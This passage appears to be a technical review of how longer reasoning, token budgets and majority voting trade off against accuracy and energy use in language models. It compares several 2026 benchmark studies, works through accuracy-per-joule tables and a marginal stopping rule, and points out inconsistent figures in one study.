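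Models close to the top of a benchmark have little left to gain. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found that, on a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, going from low to extra-high effort raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.6 points from 95.0% and GPT-5 Nano's by more than seven points from 77.0%. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, two of the strongest current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, scored 94.9% and 91.0% at low effort. Astra reached 97.8% at extra-high effort, and Fable reached 93.4% at max. Fable's reasoning grew from 125 tokens to 2,951 between low and max effort.

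*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports similarly small changes on harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.2 gained 1.5 points between medium and extra-high effort. The paper's efficiency scores imply that the model generated about six times as many tokens. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro used nearly three times as many tokens at max effort as at high effort but scored 1.7 points lower, a difference of only about three questions.

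Some declines in accuracy are too large to be noise. *CaveBench* (2026) tested models on reconstructing 200 sequences of six physical events. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 43 fully right at medium effort and 16 at high. Its reasoning grew by only 9%, from about 5,280 to 5,770 tokens, so the effort setting probably changes more than the length of the reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol kept improving, from 59.5% at low effort to 67.0% at medium and 74.0% at high. Its accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points per 1,000 extra reasoning tokens from low to medium effort, and by about 3.4 from medium to high.

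Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy by filling the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on large data-analysis tasks. GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in reasoning effort, and going from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high. It was the only model that ran out of context, which happened in 65 runs, because its window is shorter.

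Other effort curves are too noisy to show a trend. In the 2026 study *Bench the Weights*, where agents debug neural networks under a time limit, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low effort, 35% at medium and 50% at extra-high. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 23% and 29% at all four levels, but its two runs at medium scored 18% and 28%. Single runs at each level could easily be misread as evidence for or against overthinking.

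Returns can grow from one effort level to the next. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests the scientific judgment of agents that run experiments. By its measure, Claude Opus 5.5's results were 2.9 times better at high effort than at the default setting, and 28 times better at extra-high. The median output grew from 5,100 to 47,000 tokens between high and extra-high, so most of the improvement came from a ninefold increase in text. The extra-high result is based on one run per task.

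### Where the curves flatten

In the table below, a curve counts as flat from the lowest setting that scores within two points of the model's best. If only the highest setting does, the curve counts as still rising. This rule is rough because many scores are uncertain by more than two points, especially on AIME 2026, which has only 30 problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Score (%) at each setting | Flat from |
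|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b | 79.2 at 512 tokens, 92.3 at 1,024, 94.9 at 4,096 | Between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens |
| MATH-500 | gpt-oss-20b | 30.0 at 512 tokens, 48.2 at 1,024, 70.8 at 4,096 | Still rising at 4,096 tokens |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 46.5 at 4,000 tokens, 53.8 at 8,000, 55.8 at 12,000 | 8,000 tokens |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | s1-32B | 41.8 at 4,000 tokens, 47.1 at 8,000, 47.6 at 12,000 | 8,000 tokens |
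| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 48.2 at 4,000 tokens, 54.8 at 8,000, 55.6 at 10,000 | 8,000 tokens |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 low, 97.7 medium, 99.7 high, 99.7 extra-high | Medium |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7 low, 91.3 medium, 92.3 high, 97.0 extra-high | Still rising at extra-high |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 low, 85.3 medium, 94.7 high, 96.7 extra-high | High |
| AIME 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 low, 86.3 medium, 96.7 high, 97.3 extra-high | High |
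| AIME 2026 | Kimi K3 | 65.7 low, 89.0 high, 90.7 max | High |
| AIME 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 low, 97.3 high, 95.3 max | Low |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6-sol | 91.0 low, 90.7 medium, 92.3 high, 93.1 extra-high | High |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6-terra | 86.1 low, 87.9 medium, 89.0 high, 89.8 extra-high | Medium |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6-luna | 81.8 low, 84.8 medium, 88.9 high, 90.0 extra-high | High |
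| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.8 low, 84.6 medium, 88.8 high, 90.0 extra-high | High |
| GPQA Diamond | Kimi K3 | 84.2 low, 91.5 high, 94.3 max | Still rising at max |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | GPT-6 Astra | 17.5 low, 38.6 medium, 54.8 high, 59.3 extra-high, 62.7 max | Still rising at max |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | GPT-6 Astra | 98.0 low, 98.4 medium, 99.9 high, 98.4 extra-high, 98.6 max | Low |
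| CaveBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5 low, 67.0 medium, 74.0 high | Still rising at high |
| CaveBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 low, 21.5 medium, 8.0 high | Medium, then falls |
| Argo-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 low, 26.9 medium, 26.2 high | Medium |

How far accuracy rises depends on the benchmark as well as the model. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy levels off early on AIME 2026 because it solves nearly every problem. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy either levels off at low effort or is still rising at max effort, depending on the software used. A curve that flattens near 100% shows only that few questions are left to solve. DeepSeek-R1-32B's curves are more informative because they level off at about 55%, when the model still gets nearly half the questions wrong.

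## At what length of reasoning is accuracy per joule highest?

By one estimate, two small models doing competition mathematics reached their highest accuracy per joule at about 3,500 to 4,000 tokens. At that length both solved only about 15% of the problems, and longer reasoning roughly tripled their accuracy. It is therefore better to choose a length by weighing the value of the extra correct answers against the cost of the extra energy, which at ordinary electricity prices favours much longer reasoning.

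### Two small models on AIME 2024

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined published accuracies on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with energies from their SIMPLE law, in which each token uses more energy than the one before. The first table covers Qwen3-1.7B. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Tokens per answer | Accuracy (%) | Energy per answer (J) | Points per kJ, on average | Points per extra kJ | Points per extra 1,000 tokens |
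|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3 | 89.3 | 33.7 | – | – |
| 4,063 | 14 | 298.9 | 46.8 | 52 | 5.5 |
| 6,978 | 27 | 816.5 | 33.1 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 9,510 | 38 | 1,471.9 | 25.8 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 11,896 | 46 | 2,264.5 | 20.3 | 10 | 3.4 |

Accuracy per joule is highest at 4,063 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the model solves only 3% of the problems. Increasing the length to 4,063 tokens triples the energy but multiplies accuracy by almost five. Each further step raises energy by a larger factor than accuracy. From the shortest budget to the longest, accuracy rises 15-fold and energy 25-fold.

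The marginal return falls from 52 to 10 accuracy points per extra kilojoule, a factor of 5.2, mostly because later tokens use more energy. An extra token uses about 0.10 joules in the first step and 0.33 in the last, 3.2 times as much, while the accuracy gained per extra token falls by a factor of 1.6.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, shows a similar peak.

| Tokens per answer | Accuracy (%) | Energy per answer (J) | Points per kJ, on average | Points per extra kJ | Points per extra 1,000 tokens |
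|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2 | 131.1 | 15.3 | – | – |
| 3,515 | 15 | 311.6 | 48.1 | 72 | 8.9 |
| 5,086 | 28 | 586.3 | 47.8 | 47 | 8.3 |
| 7,330 | 41 | 1,124.6 | 36.4 | 24 | 5.8 |
| 8,145 | 44 | 1,362.6 | 32.3 | 13 | 3.7 |

For this model, accuracy per joule declines because each token uses more energy and adds less accuracy. These two effects contribute equally, each by a factor of about 2.4. The last step is uncertain because it adds only three points of accuracy, or about one problem.

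### How firm the peak is

The accuracies in these tables come from *SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025), not from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues. *SwiReasoning* tested a different way of reasoning, and the accuracies are for its baseline of ordinary chains of thought, averaged over eight runs through the 30 problems. The energies are predictions rather than measurements, mostly for chains longer than those the law was fitted to.

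Even if the law is right, its predictions for the longer budgets are probably too low for a crowded server. Shi and colleagues let chains run to 38,912 tokens, so 11,896 is presumably an average length. Because the law has a squared term, chains longer than the average add more energy than shorter ones save. If half of Qwen3-1.7B's chains had 4,000 tokens and half had 20,000, the law would give an average of about 3,260 joules, compared with about 2,300 for a chain of 12,000 tokens.

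Where the peak falls also depends on how steeply the energy per token rises. If every token used the same energy, as is nearly true when a GPU handles one request at a time, the peak would move to 9,510 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B and 7,330 for the DeepSeek model. Accuracy at those lengths is 38% and 41%.

Measurements on busy servers suggest that the truth lies in between. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave four larger models output limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Each token in the last 8,000-token stretch used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as a token in the first. The SIMPLE law would predict a rise of roughly 28 times over that range for Qwen3-1.7B. The models are too different for a direct test, but the law may well overestimate the energy use of very long chains.

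### A measured test with short limits

Vellaisamy and colleagues measured accuracy and energy with reasoning limited to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens, plus a fixed allowance for the final answer. Three models answered the 500 problems in MATH-500 and 300 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. The table gives the results on an H100.

| Benchmark | Model | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Limit with the best accuracy per joule |
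|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 26.0%, 317 J | 39.0%, 1,025 J | 68.8%, 2,351 J | 64 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.4%, 641 J | 23.2%, 1,211 J | 38.0%, 3,149 J | 256 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.6%, 761 J | 6.2%, 1,365 J | 13.4%, 2,805 J | 64 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 90.0%, 273 J | 93.7%, 950 J | 94.0%, 1,170 J | 64 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3%, 491 J | 73.0%, 1,023 J | 78.7%, 2,036 J | 64 |
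| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.0%, 759 J | 57.3%, 1,356 J | 78.3%, 2,277 J | 256 |

The largest limit gave the highest accuracy in all six cases, but never the highest accuracy per joule. The H200 used 17% to 28% less energy than the H100, but the limit with the highest accuracy per joule was always the same on both GPUs.

The GPU handled one request at a time. Yang and Armour found that this used 6.6 times as much energy per token as full batches, averaged over seven model configurations, but it should affect comparisons between token limits less. The bigger limitation is that even 1,024 tokens is far fewer than these models normally generate on competition mathematics, so the test covers only the steep early part of the curve.

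### Why the peak is a poor place to stop

Accuracy per joule can be highest when a model uses little energy and gets most answers wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had its best ratio on MATH-500 at 64 tokens, where it got 94% of the problems wrong. A program that picks a letter at random scores 25% on GPQA Diamond and uses almost no energy, so no language model could match its ratio. For this reason, Yang and Armour report score and energy separately instead of using the ratio.

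Two reasoning lengths can also have almost the same accuracy per joule but very different accuracy. On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 points per kilojoule at 3,515 tokens and 47.8 at 5,086. Choosing the shorter length for its slightly higher ratio would cut accuracy from 28% to 15%.

Accuracy per joule is the right measure to maximize only when energy is fixed, questions are unlimited and wrong answers do no harm. With one megajoule, Qwen3-1.7B could answer about 3,350 AIME-like problems at 4,063 tokens each and get about 470 right, or answer about 440 at 11,896 tokens each and get about 200 right. But most users have a particular set of questions. If there are only 440, the model would get about 60 right at the shorter length and leave most of the energy unused.

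This also works only if wrong answers are harmless. At 14% accuracy, a model gives about six wrong answers for every right one, and someone has to pick out the right ones.

### When to continue reasoning

A rule for stopping needs to include what a right answer is worth. Let V be that value, c the cost of one joule, and G(B) the chance of a right answer after B joules. The net benefit is

V × G(B) − c × B

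Spending ΔB more joules raises the chance of a right answer by ΔG. It is worth doing if V × ΔG is greater than c × ΔB, or equivalently if

ΔG / ΔB > c / V

The left side is the marginal return, and the average return doesn't appear in the rule. If a wrong answer does harm, V should also include the harm avoided by correcting it.

The last step for Qwen3-1.7B, from 9,510 to 11,896 tokens, uses 793 joules and raises the chance of a right answer by 0.08. That is 9,900 joules (2.75 watt-hours) per additional right answer, which costs about 0.06 cents at the electricity price Yang and Armour use, $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Letting the model continue is worthwhile for anyone who values a right answer at more than 0.06 cents, even though accuracy per joule peaked 8,000 tokens earlier.

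A longer chain adds to the cost of hardware as well as electricity, because it occupies the GPU for longer. Yang and Armour estimate that enough GPUs to match the speed of one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year to power. But even if the full cost were 20 times the electricity cost, the threshold would be only about one cent per right answer.

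A system that looks only one step ahead can stop too early, because the marginal return sometimes rises before it falls. This happens with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, for example, if a right answer is valued at 5 kilojoules of energy.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Value of the expected right answers (kJ) | Energy used (kJ) | Net benefit (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
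| 1,024 | 3.44 | 2.35 | 1.09 |

Of the three reasoning lengths, 1,024 tokens gives the highest accuracy per joule. Accuracy per joule falls slightly from 64 to 256 tokens, so a system that compared each length only with the next one would stop at 64.

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, build this into a model for sharing a fixed number of tokens among many questions. They describe the usefulness of *t* tokens on a question as zero up to a threshold τ, and after that as

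φ(t) = α(t − τ) × exp(−β(t − τ))

Here α sets how fast usefulness rises after the threshold and β how soon it levels off. At the best allocation, every question that receives tokens has the same marginal return, λ, which they call the shadow price. If one question had a higher marginal return than another, moving a token to it would raise the total. The best length for a question is then

t* = τ + (1/β) × [1 − W₀(λe/α)]

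The Lambert W function, W₀, gives the *w* for which *w* × exp(*w*) equals a chosen number, and *e* is about 2.718. When tokens are unlimited, λ is zero and the best length is τ + 1/β, where the curve peaks. As tokens become scarcer, λ rises and the best length shrinks towards τ.

The flat start makes a second check necessary. If φ(t*) is no greater than λt*, the question should get no tokens. For a single question, the equivalent check is whether V × G(B) exceeds c × B.

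The threshold is well supported, since very short chains on hard problems almost always fail. The fall in usefulness after the peak is less certain. Wan and colleagues fitted the curve to samples sorted by their natural length, and a long chain may fail because of an early mistake, not because of the extra tokens. They also count every token equally, so a version in joules would have to give later tokens more weight.

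### Joules per correct answer

Some researchers turn the ratio upside down. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, define joules per correct answer as

energy per token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy

Energy per correct answer penalises long answers and is infinite for a model that never succeeds. It is the inverse of accuracy per joule, so both measures are best at the same token budget. For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, energy per correct answer is lowest at 4,063 tokens, at about 2,100 joules, and rises to about 4,900 joules at 11,896 tokens. The stopping rule uses the energy per additional correct answer, which in the last step is the 9,900 joules calculated above.

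If every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success and a checker could recognise a right answer, joules per correct answer would be the expected energy of retrying until the model succeeds. On a real benchmark, a model with 14% accuracy usually solves a few problems often and most of them almost never, and on those it could keep retrying indefinitely.

Gao and colleagues compared 19 commercial services running the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that joules per correct answer ranged from 6.2 to 38.4. They estimated energy from the chips' maximum power and each service's speed rather than measuring it. The absolute figures are hard to believe because, at their estimated 0.18 to 0.62 joules per token, even the highest figure allows at most about 210 tokens per answer, far too few for a reasoning model on hard problems. Yang and Armour measured the same model's GPU energy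 at medium effort and found 1.5 watt-hours, or 5,400 joules, per correct AIME answer.

That was the lowest figure among the 29 configurations in the study that scored at least 80% on AIME. The highest was 50 watt-hours, for GLM-4.7, although it ran on different hardware. Setting a minimum accuracy first, as here, removes the main flaw of accuracy per joule, which is that it can favor systems that use little energy but are mostly wrong.

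The extra energy used per point of accuracy gained varies even more between models. When Yang and Armour doubled the output limit for the last time, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 extra watt-hour for each point it gained on AIME 2026, and GLM-5.3-Flash used 239. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, the figures were 5 and 1,869. These appear to be totals for the whole benchmark, not for each question. On AIME 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the least accurate of the four models with a limit of 32,000 tokens and the most accurate at the largest limit, so comparing models at only one limit can also lead to choosing the wrong one.

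## Which gave more accuracy for its energy when both were measured on the same models?

Longer reasoning gave more accuracy for its energy on mathematics and hard programming problems. When Jin and colleagues ran both methods on four sizes of one model family, reasoning raised accuracy much more than a majority vote over five samples. It used about 40% more energy than the vote on mathematics and about five times as much on code. On common-sense tests, neither method improved accuracy enough to justify its energy use.

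The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction, because the models without reasoning scored far below their published results and the reasoning models differed in training as well as answer length. Other studies suggest that long reasoning is worthwhile mainly on questions that need several dependent steps.

### Three versions of each model

Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size they compared a plain model that answered once, the same model with a majority vote over five sampled answers, and a reasoning version. DeepSeek had made the reasoning versions by training Qwen models of the same sizes on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

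The twelve benchmarks formed three groups:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond |
| Code | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench, MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (contest problems) |
| Common sense | HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA, MMLU, GSM8K |

Jin and colleagues ran the tests on A100 GPUs, which draw at most 500 watts each. The 32-billion-parameter models needed two. They ran each test ten times, processing 16 questions at once and limiting each answer to 32,768 tokens. For majority voting, they processed the prompt again for every sample so that each could have its own temperature.

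### Energy used by each method

The table shows energy use as a multiple of the plain model's, averaged within each group.

| Group | Vote over five samples | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.63 | 3.66 |
| Code | 2.01 | 10.4 |
| Common sense | 4.69 | 1.08 |

Five samples contain five times as many tokens as one, but on mathematics and code they used only two to three times the energy. Each extra sample added about 41% of the energy of a single answer on mathematics and about 25% on code. The plain models' answers were short, typically around 200 tokens on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, and 16 such answers leave much of an A100 idle. Running five times as many answers on the GPU raised average power by only about 5% and took much less than five times as long.

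On the common-sense tests, the models generated a single token, the letter of the chosen option. Nearly all the work was processing the prompt (prefill), which keeps the GPU busy even without extra samples, so five votes used almost five times the energy of one. Processing each prompt once and reusing the result would have saved most of the extra energy.

These multiples apply to a lightly loaded GPU. On a busy server, the vote's multiple on mathematics and code would rise towards five. The multiple for reasoning would probably rise too, because short answers gain more from fuller batches than long ones do. When Jin and colleagues increased the batch size for the 32-billion-parameter models on LiveCodeBench, the reasoning version stopped getting faster at about 128 requests, because its answers averaged 6,588 tokens and reading their caches used up the GPU's memory bandwidth.

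The highest multiple was 97.48, for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on HumanEval. HumanEval asks for short functions, so a reasoning chain of several thousand tokens is many times longer than a plain answer. There was also little accuracy left to gain, at least over a well-trained plain model. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions solves 84.8% of HumanEval.

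### Accuracy gained

On mathematics, replacing the plain 1.5-billion-parameter model with its reasoning version raised accuracy by 34.3 points at similar energy use. Replacing the same plain model with the plain 7-billion-parameter one added only 4.8 points.

On code, the reasoning version of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 17.3 points higher than the plain version and used 57.4% more energy. The plain 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.8 points higher than the plain 1.5-billion-parameter model and used 40.1% less energy. A larger model normally uses more energy per token, so the small plain model must have generated much more text. Jin and colleagues did find that some wrong answers from plain models were very long, which raises those models' energy use and makes the other methods look more efficient by comparison.

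On code, reasoning gave more accuracy for its energy at higher accuracy levels. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 28.1 points per watt-hour, compared with 20.7 for the plain 32-billion-parameter model, which used about the same energy.

Jin and colleagues plot the accuracy of voting but give no figure for its gain, which they describe as too small to justify the energy. They explain the small gain by saying that a vote can lower a model's accuracy if the model is right less than half the time, but this drop is certain only when a question has two possible answers. They also don't describe how they took a vote among programs.

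The common-sense test mostly measured how well the reasoning models answer immediately, which their training did not prepare them for. They used only 1.08 times the plain models' energy, so they can hardly have reasoned at all. Jin and colleagues instead conclude that reasoning does little for factual recall, because the plain 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the reasoning versions at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The single-token description also fits GSM8K badly, because its word problems require a number and usually several lines of working.

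### Raising the token limit

Jin and colleagues also varied the maximum answer length on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, in ten equal steps from 3,277 to 32,768 tokens. The plain models levelled off at 48.3% on MATH-500 and 23.5% on LiveCodeBench. Most of their answers ended after a few hundred tokens, so a higher limit made no difference. The reasoning models levelled off at 89.8% and 72.1%.

The smallest reasoning model scored 83.2% on MATH-500 and used 135 watt-hours in total, while the plain 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% and used 425 watt-hours. The plain model used nearly six times as much energy per correct answer.

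The reasoning curves also flattened well before the largest limit, because most chains had finished by then. Correct answers rarely took more than 12,000 tokens, while wrong ones often ran longer. Jin and colleagues estimate that a limit of 13,108 tokens would save 14% of the energy without reducing accuracy. They chose the limit and estimated the saving on the same questions, so the saving on new ones could be smaller.

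### Easy and hard questions

Harder questions led to longer reasoning chains and higher energy use, and the curve of accuracy against energy differed by difficulty level. On easy questions, small reasoning models matched large ones. Jin and colleagues use this to estimate how much energy a system could save by sending each question to a suitable model.

On the hard questions of MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model raised accuracy from 46.2% to 71.6% and used 0.4 watt-hours more per question. The 32-billion-parameter model used another 0.6 watt-hours and was almost no more accurate. On LiveCodeBench's medium questions, the 14-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 10.0% to 36.2% for 0.96 watt-hours.

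It is unclear which model the lower scores belong to. They could come from the plain 14-billion-parameter model, but 46.2% on the hardest problems would be surprisingly high, since no plain model scored above 48.3% on MATH-500 as a whole. If they come from a smaller reasoning model, the comparison is between model sizes, not between reasoning and no reasoning.

### The plain models scored too low

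The plain models scored much lower on MATH-500 than other sources suggest they should. The table compares their scores with published ones for several versions of the same models. Scores on MATH and MATH-500 should be close but not identical. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Version | Benchmark | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) | 14B (%) | 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, as Jin and colleagues measured it | MATH-500 | – | – | – | 45.7 |
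| Pretrained only | MATH | 35.0 | 49.8 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Tuned to follow instructions | MATH | 55.2 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Trained further on mathematics, short reasoning | MATH | 75.8 | 83.6 | – | – |
| Reasoning, as Jin and colleagues measured it | MATH-500 | 83.2 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Reasoning, as DeepSeek measured it | MATH-500 | 83.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The scores for the pretrained and instruction-tuned models come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, those for the mathematics-trained models from the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), and those for DeepSeek's reasoning models from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced them.

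The plain 32-billion-parameter model scored 12 points below the published result for the pretrained version and 37 points below the result for the instruction-tuned version. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 64.6% on MATH-500 itself for the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, which is higher than every plain score that Jin and colleagues report. Their plain models reached at most 23.5% on LiveCodeBench, while Qwen reports 51.2% for the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, although the two tests may have used different problem sets.

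The most likely explanation is that Jin and colleagues ran the pretrained versions, since they describe the plain models as lacking post-training. Pretrained models often continue past the answer, which would explain the run-on text. Problems with reading the final answers could explain the rest.

The low baseline inflates the apparent benefit of reasoning. In the published results, the reasoning version scores higher than the instruction-tuned one by 29 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 17 at 7 billion, 14 at 14 billion and 11 at 32 billion. Jin and colleagues measured a gap of 41.5 points between the best plain model and the best reasoning model.

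The 34.3-point gain for the smallest model on the four mathematics tests also looks too large. Published scores for its reasoning version average about 42% on these tests. The instruction-tuned model scores 55.2% on MATH and 29.8% on GPQA, so it would average about 21% even if it solved no AIME problems. The gain would then be at most about 21 points.

### How much of the gain is training

The reasoning versions had different weights from the plain models, and the two smallest also started from a different base model. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions on Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in mathematics.

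Extra training in mathematics raises accuracy even without long chains of reasoning. At 1.5 billion parameters, the mathematics-trained model scores 75.8% with ordinary short reasoning, 20.6 points above the general instruction-tuned model. The long-reasoning version scores another 8.1 points higher. At 7 billion parameters, the mathematics-trained model gains 8.1 points over the general model, and the long-reasoning version adds another 9.2.

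In a rough calculation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, either method could give more accuracy for its energy, depending on how much of reasoning's gain came from training. On mathematics, reasoning used an extra 2.66 times the plain model's energy. If reasoning gets credit for its whole 28.7-point lead over the instruction-tuned model, it gained about 11 points for each extra multiple of the plain model's energy. If it gets credit for only the last 8.1 points, it gained about 3. Voting over five samples used an extra 1.63 times the plain model's energy and, judging by the tests of larger votes described below, gains at most about 7 points per multiple.

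The distinction matters for predicting what happens when the same model reasons for longer, but not for choosing between two models that are free to download, since their training is already done. The forced-budget tests described earlier are a better basis for that prediction because they keep the parameters fixed.

Switching reasoning on and off in one model also keeps the parameters fixed. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports whole-computer energy for one such model but does not compare its accuracy in the two modes.

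| Benchmark | Reasoning | Tokens per problem | Energy per problem (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Off | 5,991 | 178.2 |
| AIME | On | 10,506 | 313.2 |
| MATH-500 | Off | 1,488 | 44.2 |
| MATH-500 | On | 1,800 | 53.6 |

Energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between the modes, so the extra energy came almost entirely from longer answers. Energy rose 76% on AIME and 21% on MATH-500, far below the 3.66-fold average that Jin and colleagues found for mathematics. Even with reasoning off, this model generated about 6,000 tokens per AIME problem.

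### More than five votes

Finding where the returns to voting begin to shrink requires accuracy at several vote sizes, which Mirzaei (2026) reports in *Sample More, Reflect Less* for two of the same model sizes. The paper ran the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 150 MATH-500 problems, generated 16 answers to each, and calculated the accuracy of smaller votes from random subsets of those answers. Going from one sample to 16 raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 44.1% to 55.8%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 67.9% to 74.4%.

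Even with 16 votes, the smaller model scored more than 25 points below its reasoning version, and the larger model scored at least 15 points below its own. A larger vote would therefore probably not have changed how Jin and colleagues ranked the methods on accuracy. In another small-model test, *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) reports that voting with a 1-billion-parameter Llama improved accuracy by 0% to 19% across MMLU subjects and used 72% to 177% more energy.

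Jin and colleagues tested voting only on the plain models, and the result can be very different with reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* gives AIME 2024 scores for a single answer and for a majority vote over 64 answers.

| Model | One answer (%) | Vote over 64 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no long reasoning | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning version | 28.9 | 52.7 | 23.8 |
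| Qwen 7B, reasoning version | 55.5 | 83.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 80.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning version | 72.6 | 83.3 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o rarely produced the right answer, so there were few correct answers for voting to select. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was right a little more than half the time, and voting brought it level with the 32-billion-parameter one. But AIME has only 30 problems, and on a busy server 64 long chains use about 64 times the energy of one. These figures show that voting can make reasoning models much more accurate on hard problems, but not that it does so efficiently.

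### Figures that do not agree

Several numbers in the study by Jin and colleagues conflict with one another.

| Figure | Problem |
|---|---|
| A gain of 34.3 points is 7.5 times a gain of 4.8 | The ratio is 7.1 |
| A gain of 26.2 points for 0.96 watt-hours is 39.5 points per watt-hour | The result is 27.3 |
| On easy questions, replacing the 32B model with the 14B one saves 11.55 times the energy on MATH-500, and replacing it with the 1.5B one saves 1.48 times on LiveCodeBench | The much smaller model should save more, so the two savings are probably swapped |
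| A token limit gives a "14% accuracy saving" without loss of accuracy | The saving is presumably in energy |
| Plain models level off at 48.3% on MATH-500, but the largest scores 45.7% | Either a smaller plain model beat the largest, or the two scores come from different settings |
| Reasoning used up to 97.48 times the energy but at most 46.26 times the tokens | Each token would have used at least 2.1 times as much energy |

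Correcting the arithmetic does not change which method gave more accuracy for its energy. The 27.3 points per watt-hour, for instance, is still far above the 3.33 that Jin and colleagues give for moving up to the 32-billion-parameter model.

The last row is harder to explain. They estimate that the cache of an average 7,845-token chain takes about 258 megabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Sixteen such chains need about 4 gigabytes, compared with roughly 14 for the parameters, so reading the cache should add less than a third to each step. Part of the remaining increase could come from a few very long chains that kept running after the others had finished, with the GPU nearly empty. Because HumanEval is small, this last stretch could take up much of a run's total time.

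### Which questions repay longer reasoning

DeepSeek's own results allow a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 across subjects. Both started from the same pretrained model, but only R1 learned to produce long chains of reasoning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so R1's gains are not due to length alone.

| Benchmark | Main demand | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Change (points) |
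|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, harder | 75.9 | 84.0 | +8.1 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, easier | 90.2 | 97.3 | +7.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | +2.3 |
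| IFEval | Following formatting instructions | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 |

The gains were largest on tasks where each step depends on earlier ones and the model without long reasoning still often fails. MATH-500 needs the same kind of working as AIME, but V3 already solved 90% of it. SimpleQA had much more room for improvement, but reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Wani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 77 comparisons of models with and without reasoning. For each, they calculated a Token Economy Score:

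score = accuracy gain in points ÷ (tokens generated with reasoning ÷ tokens generated without)

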